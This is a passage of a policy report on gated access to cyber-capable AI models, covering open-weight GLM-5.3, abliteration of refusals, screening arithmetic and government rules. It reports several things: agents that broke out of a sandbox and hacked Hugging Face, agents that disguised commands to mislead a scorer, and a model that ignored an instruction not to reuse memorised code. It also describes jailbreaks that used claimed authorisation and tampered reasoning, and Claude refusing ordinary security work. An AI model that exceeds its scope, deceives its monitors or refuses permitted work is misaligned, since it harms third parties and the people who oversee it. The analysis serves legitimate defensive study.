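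These complaints show that the problem is real, but not how common it is. The best measurement is still the 12.2% refusal rate in Campbell and colleagues' study of the student competition. The rate could be much higher for someone investigating a serious break-in, because students defending a practice network seldom have to submit thousands of real attack commands at once. Refusals can also interrupt much milder work. In April 2026, Claude Code refused when Helton asked it to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, which programmers use to track changes to code.

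### Whether vetted access would have helped

Anthropic's verification programme already existed at the time of the attack. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, some of the blocks might not have applied. In the published statements quoted here, Hugging Face does not say whether it had tried to join.

Applying after the break-in would have been too late. Since October, Anthropic has aimed to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but the agents needed less time than that to gain administrator access. A company needs approval before an attack, and most companies don't know they will be attacked. Providers could offer temporary access to incident responders whose employers they have already verified, or approve the specialist firms that companies call in after a break-in.

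Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That should help in another incident, although the refusals Hugging Face described came from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers the kind of work those models had refused.

Approved investigators would still have to protect confidential data. Their logs may contain customers' details and working passwords, and Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it store their requests. Some victims will prefer to run a model on their own machines, even if a hosted one is better and would not refuse their requests.

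Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the training organisation SANS, gives the same advice on the SANS website, in his summary of a report he co-wrote on the incident: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is sound advice for a company with suitable computers and staff. Hugging Face had both, and its engineers work with open models every day. A small charity or a local hospital would probably have to rely on a hosted model or an outside firm, so vetted access matters more to them. How well an open model can replace the best closed ones also depends on the task, because its abilities vary a good deal.

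### Other agents that exceeded their scope

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests that a partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models had no barrier to break through.

The UK AI Security Institute has found similar behaviour in models that were intentionally given internet access. In its 2026 tests with classifiers off, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. On 4 August, the Institute reported an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model was running without cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

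A rate of one run in twelve is too high for work near other people's computers. A researcher who started 50 such runs would expect about four to include something she had not permitted. But the rate counts trivial and serious breaches alike, and it would probably differ with other tasks and models. In OpenAI's own tests, its later cyber models have scored much better on staying in scope.

Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them after adding safeguards. The pause had its own drawback, because outside testers are among the people most likely to find dangerous behaviour before a model is released.

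These cases involve models from two companies, run by three organisations, which makes it unlikely that the Hugging Face attack was only a result of one badly trained prototype. But all of them come from tests in which someone had deliberately reduced the safeguards, so they are weak evidence about ordinary accounts. They are much more relevant to vetted researchers, who ask for some of the same safeguards to be removed.

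### Limiting the agent as well as checking the user

OpenAI's testers would have passed any identity check. They worked for the company that made the models, had permission to run the test and did not want to attack anyone. But vetting users does not show what an agent will do after many hours on a task it can't complete.

Security specialists disagree about where to put the limits. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that nobody can list everything a model might try, so something outside the model should enforce its limits. Gadi Evron, who advises the alliance on AI, wants controls inside agents that watch their actions and decisions, because agents can find unknown flaws in the barriers around them. Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* reports that he also wants defenders to have wider access to cyber-capable models, both commercial and open.

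The July attack partly supports both positions. The sandbox failed, as Evron would expect, and monitoring the agents' reasoning might have exposed the plan early. But agents also tried to deceive the automatic scorer about what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its own monitors read. A researcher who relied only on a record that her agent could alter might not know that the agent had left the agreed scope.

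OpenAI now uses several independent barriers, so an agent that gets past one still faces another. It runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines, restricts network traffic at two levels, and expects staff to pause a test if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. An independent researcher can't copy all of this, but she can run the agent on a machine that holds no passwords or private files and use a separate firewall to block every address except the target's. If the work requires the internet, she can allow specific sites. She should keep the logs where the agent can't reach them and be able to shut the agent down from outside the machine.

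These precautions matter for the techniques discussed earlier because those techniques can easily involve impossible tasks. A chip may have no leak for a side-channel agent to find. An agent that has to extract the hidden prompt of a shop's AI assistant may fail in conversation and start searching the shop's servers for it without the owner's permission. The researcher should set a time limit and tell the agent that "no leak found" is an acceptable answer. She also needs the firewall, since agents may ignore such instructions.

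## GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed

After Anthropic's models refused much of the work on the July break-in, Hugging Face ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, which required nobody's approval. The model's maker, Z.ai, released a stronger version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Criminals can download it as easily as investigators can, and removing most of its refusals costs a few thousand dollars. Vetting by OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore keep from criminals only the capabilities that GLM-5.3 lacks.

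### Why vetting ends at the download

OpenAI and Anthropic can enforce their rules because every request passes through systems they control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing a model's parameters: monitoring, classifiers on every request, bans and the power to withdraw the model. Refusal training remains, but users can often undo it easily.

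Z.ai also cannot withdraw GLM-5.3 now that it has published the model. It could close its own service, but copies on other people's machines would keep working. By contrast, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched that model off for every customer the same day. If someone finds a new way around GLM-5.3's refusals, Z.ai can fix it only in later versions.

For some researchers this permanence is an advantage. They can run the model without sending data to its developer, and nobody can change or retire it halfway through a project. Max Justicz suspected OpenAI of weakening Daybreak Blue, which a developer cannot do to a model that a researcher has downloaded.

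Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai was delaying the release of the parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

### What it costs to remove the refusals

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's tests of the model, including a version whose refusals the team had weakened by abliteration. Making that version took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Most users wouldn't have to pay this, because other developers published altered versions within days of the launch, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

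After GLM-5.3 was altered, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of Anthropic's three sets of harmful requests. The altered version refused 12% of the third set. It did about as well as the original on science tests and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests. The press accounts don't show that the altered version took the exploit tests described below, so an attacker using it might do slightly worse than those scores suggest.

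Running the model is a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that it takes an enormous amount of computing power. Someone with only a laptop couldn't run it, but a criminal group could rent the chips. Anthropic's bill works out to about $2 per chip per hour.

Some attackers won't need an altered version. The original GLM-5.3 refused a malicious cyber request when Anthropic's testers made it directly. It complied 64% of the time when they presented the request as an authorised red-team exercise, and 92% of the time when they tampered with its reasoning. The altered version complied every time. In the student competition, claims of authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely. GLM-5.3 apparently made the opposite mistake, complying because of a claim that anyone can make.

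Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic runs classifiers around those models, while someone using GLM-5.3 privately has no reason to install any. The classifiers may therefore explain the difference as much as better refusal training does.

### Fifty exploits in 410 attempts

Anthropic's best-known comparison used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%).

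The gap is 1.5 percentage points. To judge whether that is more than luck, one can compare it with the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two equally good models. If each model makes n independent attempts and succeeds at a rate of about p, then:

standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is 0.129 and n is 410, so the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is larger than the gap. With the usual margin of two standard errors either way, Mythos Preview could be about 6 points better or GLM-5.3 about 3 points better. The test therefore doesn't show which model is better, or that they are equal.

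Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because the attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so 410 attempts would be ten at each. A model that exploits a flaw once will probably do so again, while a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail all ten times. In the extreme case, if the model always succeeded or always failed on a given flaw, ten attempts would provide no more information than one. The effective sample would then be 41, and the standard error would be about 7.4 points.

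The true figure is probably between the two. Both models faced the same flaws, so comparing their results on each one could make the estimate somewhat more precise, but the totals alone aren't enough to do this.

Anthropic's second benchmark used 100 randomly chosen tasks in which the model had to take control of the order in which a program runs its instructions. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, again too close to rank them. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. Bad luck could explain one model scoring zero against GLM-5.3's four successes, but it is a much less plausible explanation for all four, so GLM-5.3 can probably do something that the other open-weight models in the test could not.

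Matching Mythos Preview is also less impressive than it would have been in April. In July, the US and British AI institutes ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and it failed to reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. Mythos Preview's 56 successes in Anthropic's test work out to between five and six per 41 attempts. The two tests are hard to compare because the institutes may have given the models more time or better tools, but GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview and still be far behind the summer's best closed models.

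### An exploit chain for $20.40

Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. A researcher gave it public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined the two flaws into an exploit that got past a protection built into ARM chips. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40.

The $20.40 price doesn't account for the skill of the person steering the model. An experienced researcher can probably achieve more in 20 minutes than a beginner can. Estimating the model's marginal uplift would require knowing how long the same person would have taken without it. People who kept their software up to date may also have been safe, because the flaws were already known. The $20.40 is what Z.ai charges to run the model on its own service, where the company could monitor requests. An attacker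 who wanted privacy would have to pay for the chips.

Another of Anthropic's experiments is more worrying because GLM-5.3 found flaws that were previously unknown, so it could not have copied a published answer and users had no update to protect them. The model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. A researcher spent less than an hour on the experiment over the course of a day. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer, as a defender with the same model could have done.

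### Tests from outside Anthropic

Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and is considering a stock market listing. Anthropic wants governments to test highly capable models independently, and developers to put safeguards around models with advanced cyber abilities. A rule requiring safeguards that users can't remove would be much harder for Z.ai to meet than for Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has a similar commercial interest, warned in August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

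The dispute over open weights was public before GLM-5.3 came out. More than 70 companies signed an open letter about open weights in July 2026, and Anthropic replied.

Z.ai's own results support part of Anthropic's account. Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters, noting that nobody had independently verified them.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
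| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It also gained less from another four hours, completing 25 more tasks compared with 66 more for Mythos 5. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores are so much higher than Anthropic's that the two companies probably scored the test differently, so the 54.4% and 12.2% figures aren't comparable.

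Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published results showing that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

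Irregular used the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai released. The model refused none of the attack tasks, so abliteration would not have made it accept any more of them.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were there from the start. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of these runs, the model had already found the flaw and used its memory only as support, so the share that depended on memory is lower. Irregular has seen closed models use recalled code too.

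In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. No provider monitors a private copy for such violations, so a researcher's own firewall and logs matter even more.

### Open-weight models on side channels and hidden prompts

Researchers have already used open-weight models for both techniques, apparently without removing the models' refusals. Lyu's team used GLM-5.3-Flash to study processors, Dipta's team included Qwen3-Coder in its Spectre tests, and Serpa's team used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to extract hidden codes.

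Removing the refusals would probably have added little to any of these results, because the models were already carrying out the tasks. It could help where a model gives only an outline of an attack, as some did for Dipta's team, but the altered model would still need the expertise that the guides supplied. GLM-5.3's browser exploits are weak evidence of that expertise, because finding a timing difference on an undocumented chip takes different knowledge and many careful measurements.

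### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimated the lag by finding the closed model that performed most like each open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. It measured performance on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on several simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks had 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

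| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) | Just under 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the longer attack falls outside the 4-to-7-month range. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The networks also had no security staff or defensive software, so the results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-defended company.

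The open-weight models were close behind and also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on one of the networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. GLM-5.3 came out the following month and apparently matched Mythos Preview on at least one test. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on CAISI's own combined cyber tests. The American models in that comparison included some available only to vetted users.

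The lag also varies with the task. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten scenarios based on flaws its researchers had found themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM 5.1, an earlier model than the one AISI tested, beat Opus 4.6 on this test. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have learned the answers in training. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result suggests that an open-weight model can already be ahead on some tasks even if it lags by several months on average.

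### What a head start is worth

Even if vetting works perfectly, the head start it gives defenders ends when someone releases a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters at the end of August, after a two-week delay. If the two models are roughly equal, Anthropic's first partners had a head start of a little under five months. In June, Anthropic expected similar models within 6 to 12 months, but one arrived in less than three.

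A five-month head start is useful to a company that can repair its software in that time. Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than maintainers could patch them, so they spent some of the head start waiting for repairs. Companies outside the programme benefited only if someone else's repair reached them. A hospital that first qualified for Mythos in October got access more than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3.

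Vetting therefore becomes less useful as a model ages. Checks on the newest closed models still keep attackers from capabilities they can't get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, the same checks stop few well-funded attackers, although they may still deter people who can't run a large model themselves. Defenders still face the refusals and paperwork. Providers could loosen safeguards on their older models as open-weight ones catch up. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue already does something similar, possibly for different reasons, by loosening safeguards on older models but not on the newest ones.

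## The argument over who should get less restricted models

Much of the argument over vetted access is about who should get it before open-weight models catch up. Some people would give it to nobody, and others think restricting access does more harm than good.

### Access for everyone who passes the checks

OpenAI has argued most openly for wide access. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access". Baker wanted strong models to reach everyone who needs cyber defence, including those who can't pay as much as the biggest companies. OpenAI was then opening its programme to vetted American government offices, from federal agencies to local ones.

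The argument for broad access is that nobody knows in advance where the next serious flaw will turn up or who will find it. Max Justicz found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, and he would not have been on anyone's list of important defenders. Attackers also look for the weakest target, which is more likely to be a small water company than Microsoft.

OpenAI gives narrower access than Baker argues for. It closes its upper tier to new individual applicants and keeps standard safeguards on its newest models for most users in the lower tier. Anthropic has moved the other way, replacing invitations with published tiers. By November 2026, the companies' rules differed much less than their arguments had in the spring.

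### Key defenders first

Anthropic originally argued that a slower release to a controlled group would do more for security. A repair to Firefox or Linux reaches millions of people through an ordinary update, including people who could never pass vetting. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high severity or critical.

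A small group is also easier to watch, which matters because one dishonest member could do a great deal of damage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of which were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI reported what it found, but a customer with the same model and budget might not.

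The weak point in this position is its treatment of the people who maintain free software. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that gating gives large companies a useful head start, but points out that the open-source projects they depend on have no corporate security budgets. A volunteer may receive 50 bug reports from a partner's model and have no model to check them with. Giving maintainers access, or paying for their time, would fit the position well, since their code is part of the reason large companies are vulnerable. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups was a small step towards this.

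### Nothing outside until containment works

It is hard to find anyone who clearly argues that developers should keep their least restricted models in-house until they can contain them. The closest published proposal may be the top tier in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), but vetted organisations could still use the models in that tier. Toh and Jain would ban only systems so capable that people could no longer control them. Anthropic acted on an idea similar to keeping models in-house in the summer, when it stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks.

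The best evidence for waiting is the Hugging Face break-in, which better vetting of users could not have prevented. A customer with a less restricted model and a weaker firewall than OpenAI's might have a similar accident.

While they waited, defenders could still benefit somewhat if the developer ran the model itself and reported its findings to software makers, or attacked a client's systems at the client's request. These arrangements work badly for a researcher who wants to try her own idea, such as a new way to measure a chip.

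It is hard to decide when containment is good enough. If a sandbox has no escapes in n independent runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 1,000 clean runs, that is 0.3%, or as many as about 30 escapes per 10,000 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test. The next model may also find a hole that the last one missed, so the count would have to start again with each release. Without an agreed threshold, waiting "until proven" could easily mean waiting forever, and the head start over open-weight models would run out in the meantime.

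### Open models for everyone

Toh and Jain name Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as companies that favour open weights, but supporting open weights doesn't necessarily mean wanting models without refusals. Abliteration.ai, which sells access to altered open-weight models including GLM-5.3, goes further. One of its founders, who has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

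The fairness argument is that access requirements favour large firms. Single sign-on, accreditation and a lawyer to read the terms cost a two-person company about as much as they cost a bank, which can afford them far more easily. A firm that gets access can then sell services that its rivals can't. Attackers don't apply for access, and they can remove the safeguards from some models themselves. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports a Financial Times test in which a free tool called Heretic removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. Heretic's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Most of these models are probably much weaker than GLM-5.3, so the downloads show how easy the method is, not how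 much harm it does.

The cost of running GLM-5.3 had kept some criminals from using it. Abliteration.ai removes that obstacle by offering the model through a web browser, which is also convenient for small security firms. The service had no robust identity checks when it launched.

Toh and Jain recount that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew. Capabilities have grown since, but a restriction now would come too late for GLM-5.3, and an American restriction would not bind its Chinese developer.

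### Matching the model to the user

A 2025 proposal called *differential access* offers a way to choose between these positions case by case, using three settings. The developer controls who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do.

| Approach | Abilities it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest ones, such as those open-weight models already have | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight |
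| Manage access | Medium and higher-risk ones | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Those that could give a small criminal group the reach of a state | A few selected defenders, or only the developer and governments | Most defenders stay exposed if an enemy gets a similar model |

The developer starts by rating the model in each area of security work, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). It then uses the highest rating to decide how careful to be, so a model that rates 2 at spotting intruders and 5 at writing exploits counts as a 5.

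The developer then sets a goal and rates defenders on two scales. *Maturity* is how securely and competently they could use the model, and *criticality* is how much depends on them. Makers of operating systems rate highly on both and are among the first to get access. Power and water companies are also among the first, since they are just as critical, but they need help to use the tools. Security researchers come next. Few people depend on any one of them, but they can find flaws in software that everyone uses.

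Independent researchers would have more access under this proposal than under the companies' current rules. One of its sample schemes would let large numbers of researchers and academics request exploits if they proved their identity, logged in securely for each use of the advanced features and accepted closer monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve much of that work for organisations.

The developer would share findings from the most dangerous models instead of giving access to them. According to the proposal, even sharing findings might need limits in some cases, such as side channels, which can be very hard to fix. A leak built into a processor may stay open for years, and publishing every detail could help attackers more than the processor's owners.

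The method uses a model's ability as a proxy for its risk, and its designers acknowledge that they need better threat analysis to set the levels with confidence. It also leaves most of the choices to the developer. Its designers suggest that an outside body could accredit researchers, particularly when an applicant competes with the company deciding whether to grant access.

### Toh and Jain's three tiers

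In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain published a proposal for a multi-tier system that public bodies would run. Tier 1 is for learning, Tier 2 for research and development, and Tier 3 for systems at or near the frontier.

| | Differential access | Toh and Jain's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a rating | The model and the defenders | The AI system, including any agent built on it |
| Who decides | Mainly the developer | An independent evaluation body |
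| Open weights | Suitable for modest abilities | Suitable in Tier 1, sometimes in Tier 2, never in Tier 3 |
| Security researchers | A lower priority than critical organisations, with a scheme of their own | Special access for auditors and red teams in Tiers 2 and 3 |

A system receives a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures, and the highest one counts:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences in its field, use and safety record)

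Suppose a researcher builds a side-channel agent on an older model with a capability rating of 2. Its consequences also rate 2, because she uses it only on her own chips. But the agent works alone for hours and can act on other machines, which pushes its autonomy rating towards 3. If she offers it to others for autonomous operation, its use rates 3 as well. The overall rating is then the highest of the four, max(2, 3, 2, 3) = 3, which puts the agent in the same category as the strongest models in the world.

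That treatment makes some sense after the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they ran. But it would also include many ordinary coding agents. If most useful tools end up in Tier 3, regulators can no longer use the tier to identify which of them need the most care.

Toh and Jain express the rest of the scheme mathematically. Permitted access must shrink or stay the same as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and a better safety record can widen it. They don't say by how much, so a regulator would still have to settle the question on which OpenAI and Anthropic disagree. They also concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless.

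### Screening 10,000 applicants

Any scheme that admits some people and rejects others will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a less restricted model and 1% of them mean harm. The checks catch 90% of the harmful applicants and wrongly reject 10% of the honest ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Applicants | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
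| Harmful | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 8,920 | 1,080 | 10,000 |

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, 100 of them are harmful, and the checks are right 90% of the time for both honest and harmful applicants. Ten harmful applicants get in, and 1,080 people are rejected. Of those rejected, 990 are honest, because honest applicants outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The screening still reduces the harmful share from one in 100 applicants to one in 892 members.

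Stricter checks might catch 99% of the harmful applicants and reject 30% of the honest ones. They would let in only one harmful person but turn away 2,970 honest people. For each of the nine additional harmful people they kept out, they would reject 220 more honest applicants than looser checks would. That could be justified for a model that can attack a power grid, but not for one that reviews code.

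If everyone rejected under the original checks reapplied, and the second round's mistakes were independent of the first's, 891 more honest people would get in and only nine more harmful ones. In practice, mistakes are less random. A forger may learn from each attempt, whereas a researcher without an employer will fail a company check every time, so she needs another way to qualify.

Stolen accounts have a larger effect. If thieves take over 0.5% of the honest members' accounts in a year, that adds about 45 harmful users to the ten who passed the checks. Perfect screening would keep out only ten of these 55. Hardware keys that prevented nine in ten thefts would keep out about 40, without rejecting any applicants.

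Suppose the company also monitors its members, catching 80% of the 55 harmful users and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would stop 44 harmful users, miss 11, and flag about 89 honest ones. Two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent, but the company could ask them what they were doing and restore their access, which would harm them less than never being admitted. However, monitoring catches attackers only after they have started using the model, and they keep any exploits it has written for them.

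The 90 harmful applicants who were rejected can also use an open-weight model, so as those models improve, screening provides less protection while still wrongly rejecting the same 990 applicants.

### Whether identity predicts intent

A 90% catch rate is optimistic for an identity check, because a passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do. If the 100 applicants who intended harm all had genuine documents, a check that rejected 10% of applicants regardless of intent would admit 90 of them, and they would still make up 1% of members.

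A record of responsibly reported flaws would probably be better evidence. A provider could also rely less on vetting the person and check who controls the target. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask applicants to place a code on the site to prove that they control it. An AI provider could require the same proof before letting a model attack a server, and block the model's traffic to other addresses. This would suit a shop that wants to test its own chat assistant. It wouldn't help with a chip on someone's desk or a copy of open-source software, and an intruder who already controlled the server would pass the check.

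### Logs and clients' secrets

Penetration testers often promise their clients confidentiality, and their requests to a model may describe exactly how to break into a bank. If the provider stores those requests, they could also leak from its systems.

Whether the provider needs them depends on what it wants to detect. Login times, locations and the number of requests can reveal many stolen accounts, and none of them discloses a client's secrets. Catching a dishonest member usually requires the content. OpenAI's answer is to analyse the content without reading it, while Anthropic makes most members accept storage. (Storage is separate from training: OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their usage train its models, as The Vanguard USA relays from CyberScoop.)

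Logging is therefore often compatible with confidential work, if the tester tells the client beforehand and the client agrees. A provider could also keep the logs encrypted and open them only after an alert, with the client's knowledge. Some clients, such as defence ministries, will refuse any outside storage, and their realistic choice is a model on their own machines. A provider that monitors carefully may also lose business, because many customers will prefer the provider that watches them least.

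### Independent and foreign researchers

Both companies exclude independent researchers from their upper tiers. Anthropic's requirements for those tiers mostly concern secure access, which another organization could provide. A university or a bug bounty platform could sponsor researchers and take responsibility for their conduct, or the provider could let them work on a locked-down machine that it runs. Neither arrangement would be cheap, but both seem better than assuming that researchers are trustworthy because they have a registered company.

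The companies admit some researchers outside the United States, but those researchers' access depends on the US government, as its June ban on foreign nationals using Claude Fable 5 showed. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Everyone lost access that time, but if providers start collecting users' nationalities, a future order could exclude only foreigners.

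That would harm Americans too, since they run software that people in other countries write and check. It would also push foreign researchers towards open-weight Chinese models.

### Companies or governments

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. Developers may give the US government a model with strong cyber abilities up to 30 days before other partners get it; a draft had allowed up to 90 days (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licences. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

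The order also lets developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. It contains no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order.

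Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

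There is a good case for government involvement. Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that companies don't, and they have no security product to sell. OpenAI has said it wants guidance. A company that chooses its own partners can also give some of its customers' competitors an advantage over others.

Critics worry mainly about favouritism. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable suspension arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the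 reason was safety or dislike of the company. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually be used for political ends. It prefers voluntary testing a few weeks before release, which needs no new law.

A compulsory licensing system would probably need authority from Congress. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without that authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. If courts also treated a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a judge.

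Those safeguards would be worth having even without a court order. The companies currently come closer to providing them than the government does. Anthropic publishes its requirements and aims to decide on basic applications in two days, while nobody outside the government's framework can read its rules. Anthropic, Toh and Jain, and the designers of differential access have all suggested giving an independent body some role. Such a body seems the most promising answer to the conflict of interest, provided it can work as quickly as the companies and neither they nor the White House can choose its members alone.

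### Rules in the EU and Britain

European law regulates the developer more than the user. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer then has extra duties. Toh and Jain observe that such rules barely address who may obtain a capability.

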